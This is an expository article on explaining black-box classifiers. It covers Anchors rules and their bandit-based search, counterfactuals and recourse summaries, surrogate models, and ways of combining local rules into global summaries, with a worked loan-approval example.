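# Summarising a classifier's behaviour with high-precision rules and counterexamples

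## What does it mean to summarise a classifier with rules or counterexamples?

A classifier is a function that assigns each input one label from a fixed set. For example, a bank might use one to label loan applications "approve" or "reject". An instance is one input, given as a list of values for features such as income and age. Many classifiers are too large for anyone to follow their calculations, and outsiders often cannot see the calculations at all. Researchers in explainable AI, the field that tries to make such systems understandable, therefore often treat the classifier as a black box, building their explanations only from the inputs they give it and the labels it returns.

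A local explanation accounts for one prediction, while a global explanation aims to hold over the whole input space or a whole population. Rules and counterexamples usually start as local explanations. A rule is a conjunction of conditions on features, together with the label the classifier gives when they hold ("no guarantor and low income, so reject"). A rule is an anchor for an instance if the instance meets its conditions and the prediction stays the same with at least a set probability when the other features vary.

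A counterexample is an input close to the original that the classifier labels differently. Much of the literature calls it a counterfactual. In the standard illustration, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000, and the applicant learns that an income of £45,000 would have secured it. This explanation can be given without disclosing how the model works. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell wanted the smallest change that alters the outcome, but they conceded that describing several different changes may help a person more than describing only the smallest.

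Summarising a classifier this way means selecting, merging or constructing a small number of rules or changes that together describe its behaviour on many inputs.

### A loan model with eight kinds of applicant

For example, a loan model might use three yes/no features: high income (I), low debt (D) and a guarantor (G), meaning someone who promises to repay if the borrower cannot. The model approves an applicant if G holds, or if I and D both hold. All eight combinations of these features are equally common among applicants.

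| High income (I) | Low debt (D) | Guarantor (G) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | approve |
| yes | yes | no | approve |
| yes | no | yes | approve |
| yes | no | no | reject |
| no | yes | yes | approve |
| no | yes | no | reject |
| no | no | yes | approve |
| no | no | no | reject |

The model approves five types and rejects three. Nobody needs a summary of it, because the complete table fits on the page. But each extra yes/no feature doubles the number of rows, and a table for thirty features has more than a billion.

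### From one applicant to the next

A loan model approves an applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor, but would reject them if either the income or the debt were different. It also approves an applicant with high income, high debt and a guarantor, but income doesn't affect that decision. A reader who concluded from the first case that high income gets people loans would misread the second, even though the explanation of the first was correct.

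In *Learning Global Probabilistic Explanations*, Koriche and Bounia (2026) define a local measure that fixes some of an applicant's features, redraws the rest at random and gives the probability that the label stays the same. If only "no guarantor" is fixed in the table, this probability is 3/4 for an applicant whom the model rejects, so the missing guarantor looks like a good explanation. For the applicant with high income and low debt, who also has no guarantor, it is 1/4. Their global measure averages the local one over all applicants, so it describes the model as a whole, whereas a single local score could mislead. The global score is 13/16 for the guarantor feature and 9/16 for income.

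The same thing happens with real classifiers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, looked at a model that labels film reviews positive or negative. They used LIME, a method that approximates the model around one input by a weighted sum of features. For a sentence containing "not bad", LIME gave "not" a positive weight. A reader who applied that weight to a sentence containing "not good" would expect "not" to make a positive label more likely there too, but it does the opposite. *Anchors* calls this unclear coverage, meaning that the explanation is accurate near its own input but doesn't specify which inputs count as near. A rule states which inputs it covers. For example, "Contains 'not' and 'bad', so positive" applies when both words are present and otherwise gives no answer.

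A generalisation from one case can be badly wrong. *ExSum* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) measured this on another sentiment classifier. In one review the word "memorable" had a contribution score of 0.48, which suggests that words at least as positive as "memorable" score 0.48 or more. That generalisation applies to 1.6% of the words in the corpus and is right for 3.1% of those. Making it right 90% of the time required widening the range to run from −0.01 to 1, which is too wide to convey much. Reading more explanations did not help much. With ten explanations, only a rule about stop words such as "the" and "of" held more than 80% of the time. Noting a separate range for every word in thirty reviews produced over 500 rules, too many to serve as a summary.

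People do not reliably notice when they infer more from an explanation than it supports. Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026), in *Explanation Navigator*, interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that decides on credit-limit increases. Participants generally read correctly what an explanation contained, but when they wanted something it did not contain, they often made up an assumption about how it worked and answered anyway. Access to further explanations did not reliably correct them. In an online study with 316 people, a chat interface that spelled out what an explanation could not support helped. Nine interviews is a small sample, and neither study tested if-then rules, so the findings bear on the general habit but leave open whether it extends to rules.

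### Precision, coverage and effort

In *Nothing Else Matters*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) treated whether a person can predict what the model will do as the core question of interpretability. They described the answer with three quantities. Coverage is how often people think they can predict the model. Precision is how often they are right when they think so. Effort is the work it takes to study the explanation beforehand or to make each prediction.

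The formulation explains why the "not bad" case is odd. An explanation can have low effort and high coverage, because it looks easy and people answer often, and still leave them worse informed than before if their answers are wrong. Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) treat high precision as the one indispensable requirement, arguing that someone who is confident but frequently mistaken does not understand the model.

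The same words also describe rules, with no person involved. A rule's precision is the share of the inputs it covers that get the label it states. Its coverage is the share of all inputs to which it applies. The 2018 paper writes these, for a rule A that explains the classifier f at an instance x, as

prec(A) = the probability that f(z) = f(x), with z drawn from D(z | A)

cov(A) = the probability that A(z) = 1, with z drawn from D

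where D is the perturbation distribution, the distribution of altered inputs on which the method tests the rule, D(z | A) is the same distribution restricted to inputs that meet the rule's conditions, and A(z) = 1 means that z meets them. In the loan example D is simply the eight equally common types.

The rule "G, so approve" applies to the four applicant types with a guarantor. The model approves all four, so the rule's precision is 1 and its coverage is 1/2. The rule "I, so approve" also applies to four types, but the model rejects one of them, the applicant with high debt and no guarantor. This rule's precision is 3/4 and its coverage is 1/2. On these figures, the first rule is better because it is more precise and has the same length and coverage.

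A rule can easily be precise if it is narrow. "High income, low debt and no guarantor, so approve" has precision 1 but describes exactly one type of applicant. To avoid such narrow rules, Ribeiro and colleagues asked in 2016 for the shortest rule whose precision meets a set threshold, using length as a proxy for effort. By 2018 they asked for the rule with the largest coverage among those that meet the threshold. Both versions require a search, because the number of possible rules grows exponentially with the number of features.

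Human precision can be lower than a rule's precision even when the rule is perfect. Suppose two people see the same rule, "G, so approve". The first predicts approval for anyone with a guarantor and answers "I don't know" for everyone else. Her coverage is 1/2 and her precision is 1, the same as the rule's. The second also assumes that the model rejects everyone without a guarantor. He answers for all eight types and gets seven right, so his coverage is 1 and his precision is 7/8.

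People who use a rule to predict a classifier's output may be right less often than the rule's precision suggests. In a 2018 user study, Ribeiro and colleagues set the precision threshold for their rules at 95%. They told participants to predict only when very confident and otherwise to choose "I don't know", and they counted the share of actual predictions as perceived coverage. After seeing two rules for a model that predicts income from census data, participants were right in 87.4% of the cases they answered. The whole study had 26 participants, so the gap may be partly noise. Still, a rule's precision describes the classifier on the test distribution, and how well readers predict with the rule has to be measured separately.

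Effort is the hardest of the three to measure. Experimenters time people, and algorithms count rules and conditions. Koriche and Bounia cite psychological findings that people can handle about four or five interacting variables at once. They add that counting features understates the load, because k features with c possible values each make c to the power k combinations. The number of explanations matters too. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) reports hundreds or thousands of distinct explanations for a single behaviour of an image classifier, more than an analyst could read. With the best method tried, though, five or fewer well-chosen explanations accounted for every image for each of the four behaviours studied. The main practical reason to summarise is that a method can generate far more explanations than a reader needs.

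### Changes that work for many people

Counterexamples need summarising for a slightly different reason. When each one is chosen for a single person, together they can hide a change that works for many people. Suppose the bank gives each rejected applicant one nearest counterexample. It might tell an applicant with high income to lower their debt, one with low debt to raise their income, and one with neither to find a guarantor. Each suggestion changes one feature and works. But anyone who read the three letters together would conclude that the model treats these applicants in three different ways, and would miss that a single change works for all of them.

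Adding a guarantor flips the decision for all three rejected types of applicant, while lowering the debt flips it for only one. Lowering the debt doesn't help the applicant whose debt is already low, and the applicant with low income and high debt is still rejected after paying it down.

Rawal and Lakkaraju (2020) argued for summaries of this sort in *Beyond Individualized Recourse*. They studied recourse, a change a person could make to turn an unfavourable prediction into a favourable one. Someone deciding whether to deploy a model wants to know, for instance, whether the changes required differ between racial groups, but with single counterexamples they can only audit one individual at a time. Rawal and Lakkaraju's summaries consist of statements such as "if debt is high, make it low", each applying to a subgroup.

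To measure coverage, Rawal and Lakkaraju count every rejected person who meets the condition, whether or not the change succeeds, and they count the failures separately. "If debt is high, make it low" covers two of the three rejected types and fails for one of them, so its validity, the share of proposed changes that flip the prediction, is 1/2. "Add a guarantor" covers all three with validity 1. Neither figure measures how hard a change is to make, and finding a guarantor may well be harder than paying off a card.

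Most available tools still explain one instance at a time. *CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026) collects 14 methods for a benchmark. Ten of them work this way, two explain groups of instances and two produce global explanations.

### Summaries with gaps and models that imitate

There is an older way to describe a whole classifier, which is to train a simple model to imitate it. Researchers call the imitation a surrogate. It might be a small decision tree that learns from the black box's own labels, and its quality is its fidelity, the share of inputs on which the two agree. (Some authors turn the scale round: in *ExplainReduce* (2025) fidelity is an average loss, so lower is better.)

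For the loan model, the simplest decent surrogate is "approve exactly when there is a guarantor". It gives a prediction for every applicant and has a fidelity of 7/8. Its one error is rejecting the applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor, whom the real model approves. Nothing in the surrogate marks that prediction as doubtful. Ribeiro and colleagues raised this objection in 2018, arguing that a simple model cannot fully capture a complex one and that its users cannot tell where it fails.

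The rule "G, so approve" uses the same single condition as the surrogate and is never wrong. The two differ only in the other half of the table, where the surrogate predicts rejection and the rule gives no answer. A reader who has to act on every case may prefer the surrogate, since it gets seven of the eight cases right while the rule covers only four. An auditor who will rely on each statement has reason to prefer the rule, and can query the model about the remaining cases.

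Leaving inputs out also makes a classifier easier to summarise. In *Understanding surrogate explanations*, Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021) showed on toy data that a surrogate describing a smaller region can match the black box more closely at the same complexity, or equally well with a simpler form. They caution that an accurate account of a tiny region is of little use. But a few rules can still cover most inputs. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues found that two rules covered 65% of inputs for an income classifier built from 400 decision trees, and 81% for a similar model of hospital readmissions. They noted that both models behave simply over much of their input space, which suits rules.

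Some recent systems deliberately leave some inputs without a rule. *CFIRE* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2025) describes each class by boxes, which set a lower and an upper limit on each of a few features. Each box is drawn as tightly as possible around observed instances, so an input outside every box falls under no rule. *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box* (Müller, Toborek and colleagues, 2026) requires a surrogate to match the black box on every recorded prediction, and its documentation to specify when an input is not covered. If a new prediction contradicts the rules, a fixed procedure revises them.

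Requiring a rule to hold for every past case is a strong condition, but it doesn't guarantee that the rule will hold for new ones. *An Interpretable Model with Globally Consistent Explanations for Credit Risk* (2018) gives a rule with two conditions, a low external risk score and heavy use of revolving credit. The model rates all 700 past customers who meet both conditions as high risk, but it could rate the next such customer differently.

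In the loan model, four rules can close the gaps entirely without losing any precision. "G, so approve" and "I and D, so approve" cover the five approved types. "No G and no I, so reject" and "no G and no D, so reject" cover the other three. Together these rules use seven conditions, whereas one condition was enough for half the applicants.

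## How is a high-precision rule found for one prediction?

The four rules that describe the loan model came straight from its table. For a classifier too large to tabulate, a method has to find rules by feeding in inputs and recording the labels. The Anchors method, which Ribeiro and colleagues published in 2018, is a popular way to do this. It starts from a single instance and its prediction. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of explanation methods, treats Anchors as one of two basic designs for approximating a classifier around one input. The other is LIME, the weighted-sum method from the "not bad" example.

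### The condition and the aim

Let A be a rule whose conditions the instance x meets, with precision prec(A) and coverage cov(A) as defined earlier. The rule is an anchor for x if

prec(A) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold that the user sets, usually 0.95. Computing the precision exactly would mean running the classifier on every possible altered input. The method estimates it from a sample instead, and a sample can mislead. Ribeiro and colleagues therefore ask for the condition to hold with high probability:

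P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

A rule's true precision is fixed, so the probability here comes from random sampling. With δ = 0.05, the procedure should accept a rule whose precision is below τ at most about one time in twenty.

Many rules can pass this test, including very narrow ones, so the method looks for the one with the widest coverage:

maximise cov(A) subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ

There are too many possible rules to try them all, so the method builds rules up from nothing.

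### Adding one condition at a time

The search starts from the empty rule, which applies to every input, and adds one condition per round. Take the loan applicant with high income, low debt and no guarantor, whom the model approves. These are all the rules that the applicant meets:

| Conditions | Precision for "approve" | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| none | 5/8 | 1 |
| high income | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| low debt | 3/4 | 1/2 |
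| no guarantor | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| high income, low debt | 1 | 1/4 |
| high income, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| low debt, no guarantor | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| all three | 1 | 1/8 |

The simplest version of the search keeps only the most precise candidate from each round. In the first round, high income and low debt tie at 3/4. Suppose the search picks high income. In the second round, adding "no guarantor" lowers the precision to 1/2, while adding "low debt" raises it to 1. That is above 0.95, so the search stops with the rule "high income and low debt, so approve".

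### Spending queries where the answer is in doubt

The search has to estimate the precisions in the table by testing candidate rules, and each test takes one query to the classifier. A fixed number of tests per candidate would waste queries on rules that are clearly imprecise and fail to separate rules with similar precision.

Ribeiro and colleagues treat choosing among candidate rules as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler faces several slot machines with unknown payouts. Here the goal is only to identify the best machine. Each candidate rule is an arm, or slot machine. To pull an arm, the algorithm draws an altered input that meets the rule's conditions and scores 1 if the classifier gives it the same label as x, and 0 otherwise, so the arm's average payout is the rule's precision.

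The algorithm that decides which arm to pull is KL-LUCB, from Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan (2013), in *Information Complexity in Bandit Subset Selection*. It puts a confidence interval around each candidate's precision. After n tests with an observed share p of matching labels, the interval contains every value q for which

n · [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))] ≤ β

The expression in square brackets is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (the "KL" in the name), which grows as q fits the observed share less well. A larger β makes the interval wider, and β rises as δ falls.

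In each round, the algorithm picks two candidates: the one with the highest observed precision and, among the rest, the one with the highest upper bound. It tests both once more and updates their intervals. It stops when the second candidate's upper bound exceeds the first's lower bound by no more than a tolerance ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the first candidate's true precision is then within ε of the best candidate's.

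Suppose β is 3, which is roughly ln(1/0.05), and each of the three one-condition rules has been tested 100 times, with results that match its true precision. The intervals for high income and low debt both run from about 0.64 to 0.84, and the one for "no guarantor" runs from about 0.16 to 0.36. From here on, the algorithm tests only the first two rules. Their true precisions are equal, so more testing can't separate them, and the algorithm stops only when the tolerance ε is met. With ε = 0.1, that takes about 450 tests of each.

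Real runs need more tests. In the code of Alibi, an open-source library from the software company Seldon, β starts at about 12 for three features and δ = 0.05, and it grows as sampling continues. The tolerance ε also has a large effect on the number of tests. *Pure Exploration in Infinitely-Armed Bandit Models with Fixed-Confidence* (2018) gives a bound for a variant of KL-LUCB that grows with 1/ε² in the worst case, so halving the tolerance can quadruple the number of tests.

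An older approach, a kind of "racing", samples all remaining arms equally and discards them one by one. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) dates it to 1964. Kaufmann and Kalyanakrishnan compared racing with sampling that concentrates on the undecided arms, and found strong evidence in favour of concentrating. In 2016, a forerunner of Ribeiro and colleagues' method used a cruder bound on the differences in precision to decide when one condition beat the rest.

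The best candidate is an anchor only if it also meets the precision threshold τ. If its interval contains τ, the algorithm keeps testing until the whole interval lies on one side. In the loan example, "high income and low debt" passes every test. With β = 3, its lower bound rises above 0.95 after 59 tests, because a rule with a true precision of only 0.95 would pass 59 in a row less than 5% of the time.

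### Keeping several candidates

A search that keeps one rule at a time cannot undo a bad choice. It also stops at the first rule that qualifies, which is short but may not have the widest coverage.

Suppose 10% of applicants have a guarantor, 80% have high income and 80% have low debt, all independently. For an applicant who has all three, the one-condition search would stop at "guarantor, so approve", which covers 10% of applicants. "High income and low debt, so approve" is just as precise and covers 64%, but the search never reaches it because it has two conditions.

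The full method therefore runs a beam search, keeping the B most precise candidates from each round for the next. KL-LUCB picks these B candidates in much the same way as it picks one. When a candidate qualifies as an anchor, the search records it if it has higher coverage than the best anchor so far, then continues. Adding a condition cannot increase a rule's coverage, so the search drops any candidate whose coverage is no higher than the recorded anchor's. When no candidates remain, it returns the recorded anchor.

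Ribeiro and colleagues used B = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, with τ = 0.95. On the original loan example, a beam of ten keeps all three one-condition rules, so the tie doesn't affect the result. The second round tests all three pairs, and only "high income and low debt" qualifies, with coverage 1/4. The rule with all three conditions covers only 1/8, so the search discards it without any queries and returns the pair. In the version with rare guarantors, the search records "guarantor" in the first round and replaces it with "high income and low debt" in the second.

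The statistical guarantee covers each selection step but not the search as a whole. The search may miss a rule with wider coverage because the rule's early versions were too imprecise to stay in the beam.

The software that people run often differs from the published method. Coverage can take a lot of computation, and Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau (2023) note in *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* that the default implementation for text looks for the shortest qualifying rule instead. Alibi's version for tables does aim for coverage, but its defaults are δ = 0.1, a tolerance of 0.15 and a beam of one, according to Seldon's reference page, *anchor tabular*. In the rare-guarantor example, a beam of one would most likely keep only "guarantor" after the first round, and so return the rule that covers 10%.

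Alibi can also return a rule that fails the precision test. This can happen because it sorts numerical features into ranges, split at the quartiles by default. If a model approves incomes above £30,000 and one range runs from £25,000 to £40,000, no condition on income can separate the approvals from the rejections inside that range. When no rule reaches the threshold for this reason, Alibi returns the failing rule with the widest coverage, so users should check the precision it reports.

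### Where the altered inputs come from

Everything in the search depends on the perturbation distribution, and each type of data needs its own.

For tables, Ribeiro and colleagues pick random rows from a validation dataset and, in each one, set the features named in the rule to the required values. This preserves the relationships among the remaining features, though their combination with the fixed ones may be odd.

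For text, a rule requires certain words to be present. The method in the 2018 paper replaces the other words with random words of the same part of speech, favouring those with similar meanings, so the altered sentences stay readable. The released code uses a simpler method. According to Lopardo and colleagues, it replaces each word outside the rule, with probability 1/2, by a placeholder for an unknown word. This can produce meaningless sentences.

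They used the placeholder version to check whether the method finds the right words when the right answer is known. They tested it on a linear classifier, which adds up a weight for each word (scaled by how distinctive the word is in the corpus) and predicts "positive" if the total is above zero. Each unprotected word is kept half the time, so the total is a sum of many independent terms. It therefore roughly follows a normal distribution, and its chance of exceeding zero has a simple formula. From that formula they proved that the chosen rule contains only words that push towards the prediction, starting with those that push hardest. The proof covers an idealised search that examines every rule. When they ran the actual software on three sets of reviews, the rules mostly matched the proved result, but less so for easy predictions, where several rules qualify and the software picks one at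 random.

For images, the method divides the picture into patches of similar pixels, called superpixels. A rule specifies which patches to keep, and the method lays another picture over the rest. Alibi can also fill each hidden patch with its average colour. Ribeiro and colleagues explained a "beagle" prediction this way, and the classifier still predicted "beagle" with over 90% confidence when parts of the dog were surrounded by water, sky or a human body. They acknowledged that such pictures are quite unrealistic.

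### How anchors compared with LIME

Before testing human participants, Ribeiro and colleagues simulated users on three datasets. The tasks were to predict whether a person in census data earns more than $50,000, whether a released prisoner is arrested again, and whether a loan on the Lending Club website goes bad. For each dataset, they trained a logistic regression, a set of 400 boosted trees (small decision trees that each correct the errors of the earlier ones) and a small neural network. They generated an explanation for every instance in a validation set and applied these explanations to a separate test set.

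A reader of an anchor is easy to simulate because the reader predicts when the rule applies and otherwise gives no answer. LIME's coverage is unclear, so the researchers simulated two readers for it. The naive reader applied LIME's weights to every test input. The tuned reader answered only when the weights gave a probability above a cut-off, which the researchers chose so that this reader's average precision matched the anchors'.

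| Data | Model | Precision, anchor | Precision, naive LIME | Coverage, anchor | Coverage, tuned LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | logistic regression | 95.6% | 81.0% | 10.7% | 21.6% |
| Income | boosted trees | 96.2% | 81.0% | 9.7% | 20.2% |
| Income | neural network | 95.6% | 79.6% | 7.6% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest | logistic regression | 95.8% | 76.6% | 6.8% | 17.3% |
| Rearrest | boosted trees | 94.8% | 71.7% | 4.8% | 2.6% |
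| Rearrest | neural network | 93.4% | 65.7% | 1.1% | 1.5% |
| Loans | logistic regression | 99.7% | 80.2% | 28.6% | 12.2% |
| Loans | boosted trees | 99.3% | 79.9% | 28.4% | 9.1% |
| Loans | neural network | 96.7% | 77.0% | 16.6% | 5.4% |

Anchors were far more precise than naive LIME in all nine cases. Tuned LIME had higher coverage than anchors in five cases, including all three income models, and anchors had higher coverage in the other four.

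A real user could not know the tuned reader's cut-off, though. The researchers set it by looking at the test answers, and the right value ranged from 67% to 91%. LIME's weights seem to sometimes contain enough information to cover more inputs than an anchor, but a reader can't tell from the weights which inputs those are.

The average anchor for the boosted trees on income data does not apply to about nine people in ten, so a summary of the whole model needs several anchors that complement each other. Coverage was highest on the loan data, where a single condition was often enough to predict the model's output. One such anchor was "FICO score (a common American credit score) of 649 or less, so bad loan".

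Two of the nine average precisions fell below the 95% target. The target applies to the perturbation distribution, which real test inputs may not follow. *ReasonX* (2026) found a similar shortfall on 100 people from the same income data. Anchors had average precisions of 0.887, 0.893 and 0.930 at thresholds of 0.80, 0.90 and 0.95. Average coverage fell from 23.4% at the loosest threshold to 17.4% at the strictest, while the average rule grew from 1.6 conditions to 2.7.

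### Predictions near the decision boundary

Some predictions have no short anchor. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a married man in the income data, a blue-collar worker in his late twenties or thirties who finished high school. The model predicts that he earns more than $50,000, but with a probability of only 0.57. His anchor requires nine conditions:

- he lives in the United States
- his capital loss is low
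- he is white
- his relationship status is "husband"
- he is married
- he is over 28 and at most 37
- he is male
- high school is his highest education
- he has a blue-collar occupation

The rule sets conditions on nine of the twelve features in the data, omitting only his type of employer, capital gains and working hours. Very few other people meet all nine conditions, and a reader learns little from the rule except that the prediction was near the classifier's decision boundary.

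Suppose a linear text classifier counts positive and negative words and predicts "positive" if there are more positive ones. The search protects some words and deletes each of the others with probability 1/2. In a review with eight positive words and two negative ones, protecting a single positive word keeps the label the same 98% of the time. In a review with six positive and four negative words, protecting one positive word keeps it the same only 75% of the time. Protecting three gives just under 94%, and it takes four to pass 95%. The second review is closer to the decision boundary, so random deletions change its label more often and the rule has to include more words. Each extra word makes the rule apply to fewer other reviews.

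Very rare classes can cause the same problem, because most altered inputs fall into a more common class. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that LIME may be preferable in these cases because its weights at least show which features matter, although readers may still apply the weights too widely.

### Making the search cheaper

Ribeiro and colleagues reported that their explanations took between a few seconds and a few minutes each. The time rises steeply with the number of features, because each round tests every condition not yet in the rule. When Müller and colleagues ran Anchors on two datasets of about 1,000 inputs each, it took an average of 397 seconds with 9 features and 7,504 seconds, over two hours, with 57. Queries to large language models are also slow and may cost money.

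Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *MAnchors*, cut this cost by reusing earlier searches. Their method stores an early, general version of each rule it finds, one with a precision of at least 0.8. When a new input arrives, it looks for a similar one in its memory. If it finds none, it runs the ordinary search and stores the result. If it does find one, it adapts the stored rule in two steps:

1. It swaps each condition for the closest match in the new input. For example, a rule based on "best" in one positive review might become a rule based on "nice" in another.
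2. It resumes the ordinary search from the adapted rule, adding conditions until the precision reaches the usual threshold.

Starting partway saves rounds of testing, and the final precision check is the same as in the original. The savings were largest where queries were slowest:

| Task | Model | Anchors (seconds per input) | MAnchors (seconds per input) | Speed-up | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
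| Film reviews | Llama 3 8B | 513 | 59 | 8.74× | 87% |
| Film reviews | random forest | 32.1 | 18.9 | 1.69× | 32% |
| Images | YOLOv8 | 61.3 | 31.9 | 1.92× | 47% |
| Income | random forest | 8.5 | 4.0 | 2.11× | 54% |
| Income | neural network | 0.23 | 0.12 | 1.87× | 51% |
| Income | boosted trees | 0.18 | 0.10 | 1.76× | 46% |

With another language model, Gemma 2 2B, the method was 4.56 times as fast on one text dataset and 2.91 times as fast on a second.

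The rules got slightly worse. For Llama, average coverage fell from 0.10 to 0.09 and average length rose from 4.3 conditions to 5.4. For Gemma, coverage fell from 0.17 to 0.13 on the first dataset and from 0.50 to 0.48 on the second. Yu and colleagues attribute this to stored inputs that weren't similar enough. The adapted rule then starts with poorly chosen conditions, and the search has to add more to compensate. Requiring a closer match reduces the problem but makes the memory useful less often.

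The experiments also used δ = 0.6, which by the formula above corresponds to only 40% confidence that a rule meets the threshold, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues required 95%. With a stricter setting, both methods would need more samples, and the speed-up might be different.

An ordinary anchor for text can require that "not" and "bad" both appear, but it can't require that "not" come first. *ReX* (2022), published at the AAAI conference in 2025, adds conditions on position and order to the rules, such as one word coming at least a certain distance after another. To test these conditions, it varies the length and word order of the altered inputs. Applied to LIME and Anchors on three models of text and other sequences, it made explanations cover 275.6% more inputs on average.

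*ReasonX* avoids the search by training a small decision tree as a surrogate and reading each instance's rule off the branch it falls into. On the income data with a threshold of 0.95, a tree three levels deep gave rules with an average precision of 0.979 and coverage of 69%, against 0.930 and 17% for anchors. Once the tree existed, looking up a rule took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 0.3 seconds for an anchor. But the tree gave a rule for only 70 of the 100 people, because the other 30 fell into branches where it was wrong or not confident enough, while Anchors returned a rule for everybody. The tree's averages therefore leave out many of the harder cases, where anchors tend to be long and cover few people.

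## How are many single-prediction rules combined into one summary?

Running the Anchors search on a thousand inputs gives up to a thousand rules, many of them near-duplicates and most of them narrow. A method can turn these into a readable summary by keeping a few of the rules unchanged or merging them into broader ones. It can also skip the single-prediction rules and learn a short set of rules directly from the classifier's outputs.

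### Picking a few rules

The simplest approach is to select a subset of the rules. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, assumed that a reader has the patience for only a fixed number of explanations. They were working with LIME, so they chose explanations that together mention as many important features as possible. Each anchor is a rule that applies to a defined set of inputs, so Ribeiro and colleagues (2018) could instead pick the K anchors that together cover the most instances in a validation set.

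Finding the best K rules is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. The method therefore works greedily, at each step adding the rule that covers the most instances not yet covered. On the four exact rules of the loan model, where G is a guarantor, I is high income and D is low debt, it runs like this:

| Step | Rule added | New applicant types | Total coverage |
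|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | G, so approve | 4 | 50% |
| 2 | no G and no I, so reject | 2 | 75% |
| 3 | no G and no D, so reject | 1 | 87.5% |
| 4 | I and D, so approve | 1 | 100% |

Each of the last three rules covers two types on its own. But "no G and no D" adds only one new type in step 3, because step 2 already covered the applicant who has none of the three advantages. "I and D" also adds only one, because step 1 already covered the applicant who has all three.

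This pattern of diminishing returns is called submodularity. Let cover(S) be the number of instances that at least one rule in the set S covers. If S is part of a larger set T, then for any further rule r

cover(S + r) − cover(S) ≥ cover(T + r) − cover(T)

The greedy method's guarantee follows from this. Suppose the best possible K rules cover N instances. Adding all K of them to the current selection would close the gap between its coverage and N, so at least one of them must close at least 1/K of the gap by itself. The greedy step does at least as well as that rule. After K steps, the remaining gap is at most (1 − 1/K)^K times N, which is less than N/e. The greedy selection therefore covers at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best selection covers.

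The greedy method does not always find the best set of rules. Suppose two rules cover 35 applicants each, with no overlap, and a third covers 20 applicants from each of those groups, 40 in total. With K = 2, the greedy method takes the third rule first and then gains only 15 more applicants, for a total of 55, whereas the first two rules together cover 70.

The selection can still be much better than a random one. For the boosted-tree model of rearrest, ten selected anchors covered about half the test cases, while a single anchor covered 4.8% on average.

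Picking rules by coverage alone ignores which labels they give. With K = 1, the loan summary has no rule for rejections. Müller and colleagues found that this often happened when they tested CFIRE, their own method, against Anchors on 700 small neural networks, 50 for each of 14 datasets. They let the greedy pick keep as many anchors as CFIRE had rules. For 564 networks, the picked anchors either left some class without a rule or were no more precise than chance. With no limit on the number of rules, the number fell to 65, but the summaries were 2.2 times as long on average.

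### Merging rules into broader ones

Selection can't improve the rules themselves, so if every anchor is narrow, every summary made from them is narrow too. In a preliminary experiment, *Open the Black Box Data-Driven Explanation of Black Box Decision Systems* (2018) instead generalised about 600 single-prediction rules into about 50, with similar fidelity.

Setzu, Guidotti and colleagues (2021), in *GLocalX*, developed this idea into a full algorithm. It starts with each local rule as a set of its own and merges sets in pairs:

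1. It measures how similar two sets are by dividing the number of inputs that both cover by the number that at least one covers.
2. It takes the most similar pair and merges them, using a batch of 128 inputs. Where rules with the same label cover the same input, it joins them, keeping only the features that both mention and widening the ranges to include both. Where the labels differ, it leaves the more faithful rule alone and trims the other one's ranges.
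3. It accepts the result if the Bayesian information criterion, a score that rewards fidelity and penalises long rules, does not get worse. Otherwise it tries the next pair.
4. When no merge passes this test, it stops and keeps only the most faithful rules for each label.

In the loan model, the two rejection rules are the most similar pair. Together they cover three types of applicant, and both cover one of these, so their similarity is 1/3. Their only shared condition is "no guarantor", so joining them gives "no guarantor, so reject". This rule is shorter and broader, but its precision is only 3/4, because the model approves applicants with high income, low debt and no guarantor.

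If the algorithm accepts this merge, "I and D, so approve" and "no G, so reject" both apply to that applicant. The two rules have no feature in common, so there is nothing to trim. In such cases GLocalX uses the more accurate rule, here "I and D", which gives the right answer. The summary now has three rules and four conditions, down from four rules and seven conditions. It still gets all eight types right, but the reader has to know which rule takes priority.

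Trimming one feature at a time can also remove too much. Setzu and colleagues give the example of a rule that approves managers aged 20 or over and a more faithful rule that denies unemployed people aged 25 or over. After trimming, the approval rule applies only to managers aged 20 to 25. It no longer covers older managers, even though the denial rule never applied to them.

The experiments used local rules from LORE, a method that fits a small decision tree to altered inputs around each instance. The table compares GLocalX with keeping every local rule and with decision trees trained on the classifier's outputs. Each cell gives the fidelity, with the number of rules in brackets.

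| Data | Model | All local rules | GLocalX | Tree of depth 4 | Full tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | neural network | 0.880 (6,838) | 0.912 (5) | 0.908 (28) | 0.917 (1,068) |
| Rearrest | random forest | 0.658 (1,515) | 0.870 (6) | 0.886 (30) | 0.906 (452) |
| Tax fraud | random forest | 0.794 (2,013) | 0.854 (26) | 0.836 (28) | 0.853 (976) |
| Credit risk | random forest | 0.766 (210) | 0.786 (2) | 0.796 (28) | 0.830 (76) |

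Keeping every local rule gave the worst fidelity in all four rows. A rule that is right near its own instance can be wrong further away, and with more rules, a wrong one is more likely to decide a case. GLocalX did about as well as the shallow tree, with fewer rules. It had fewer partly because Setzu and colleagues set the final filter to leave fewer rules than the smallest competitor had.

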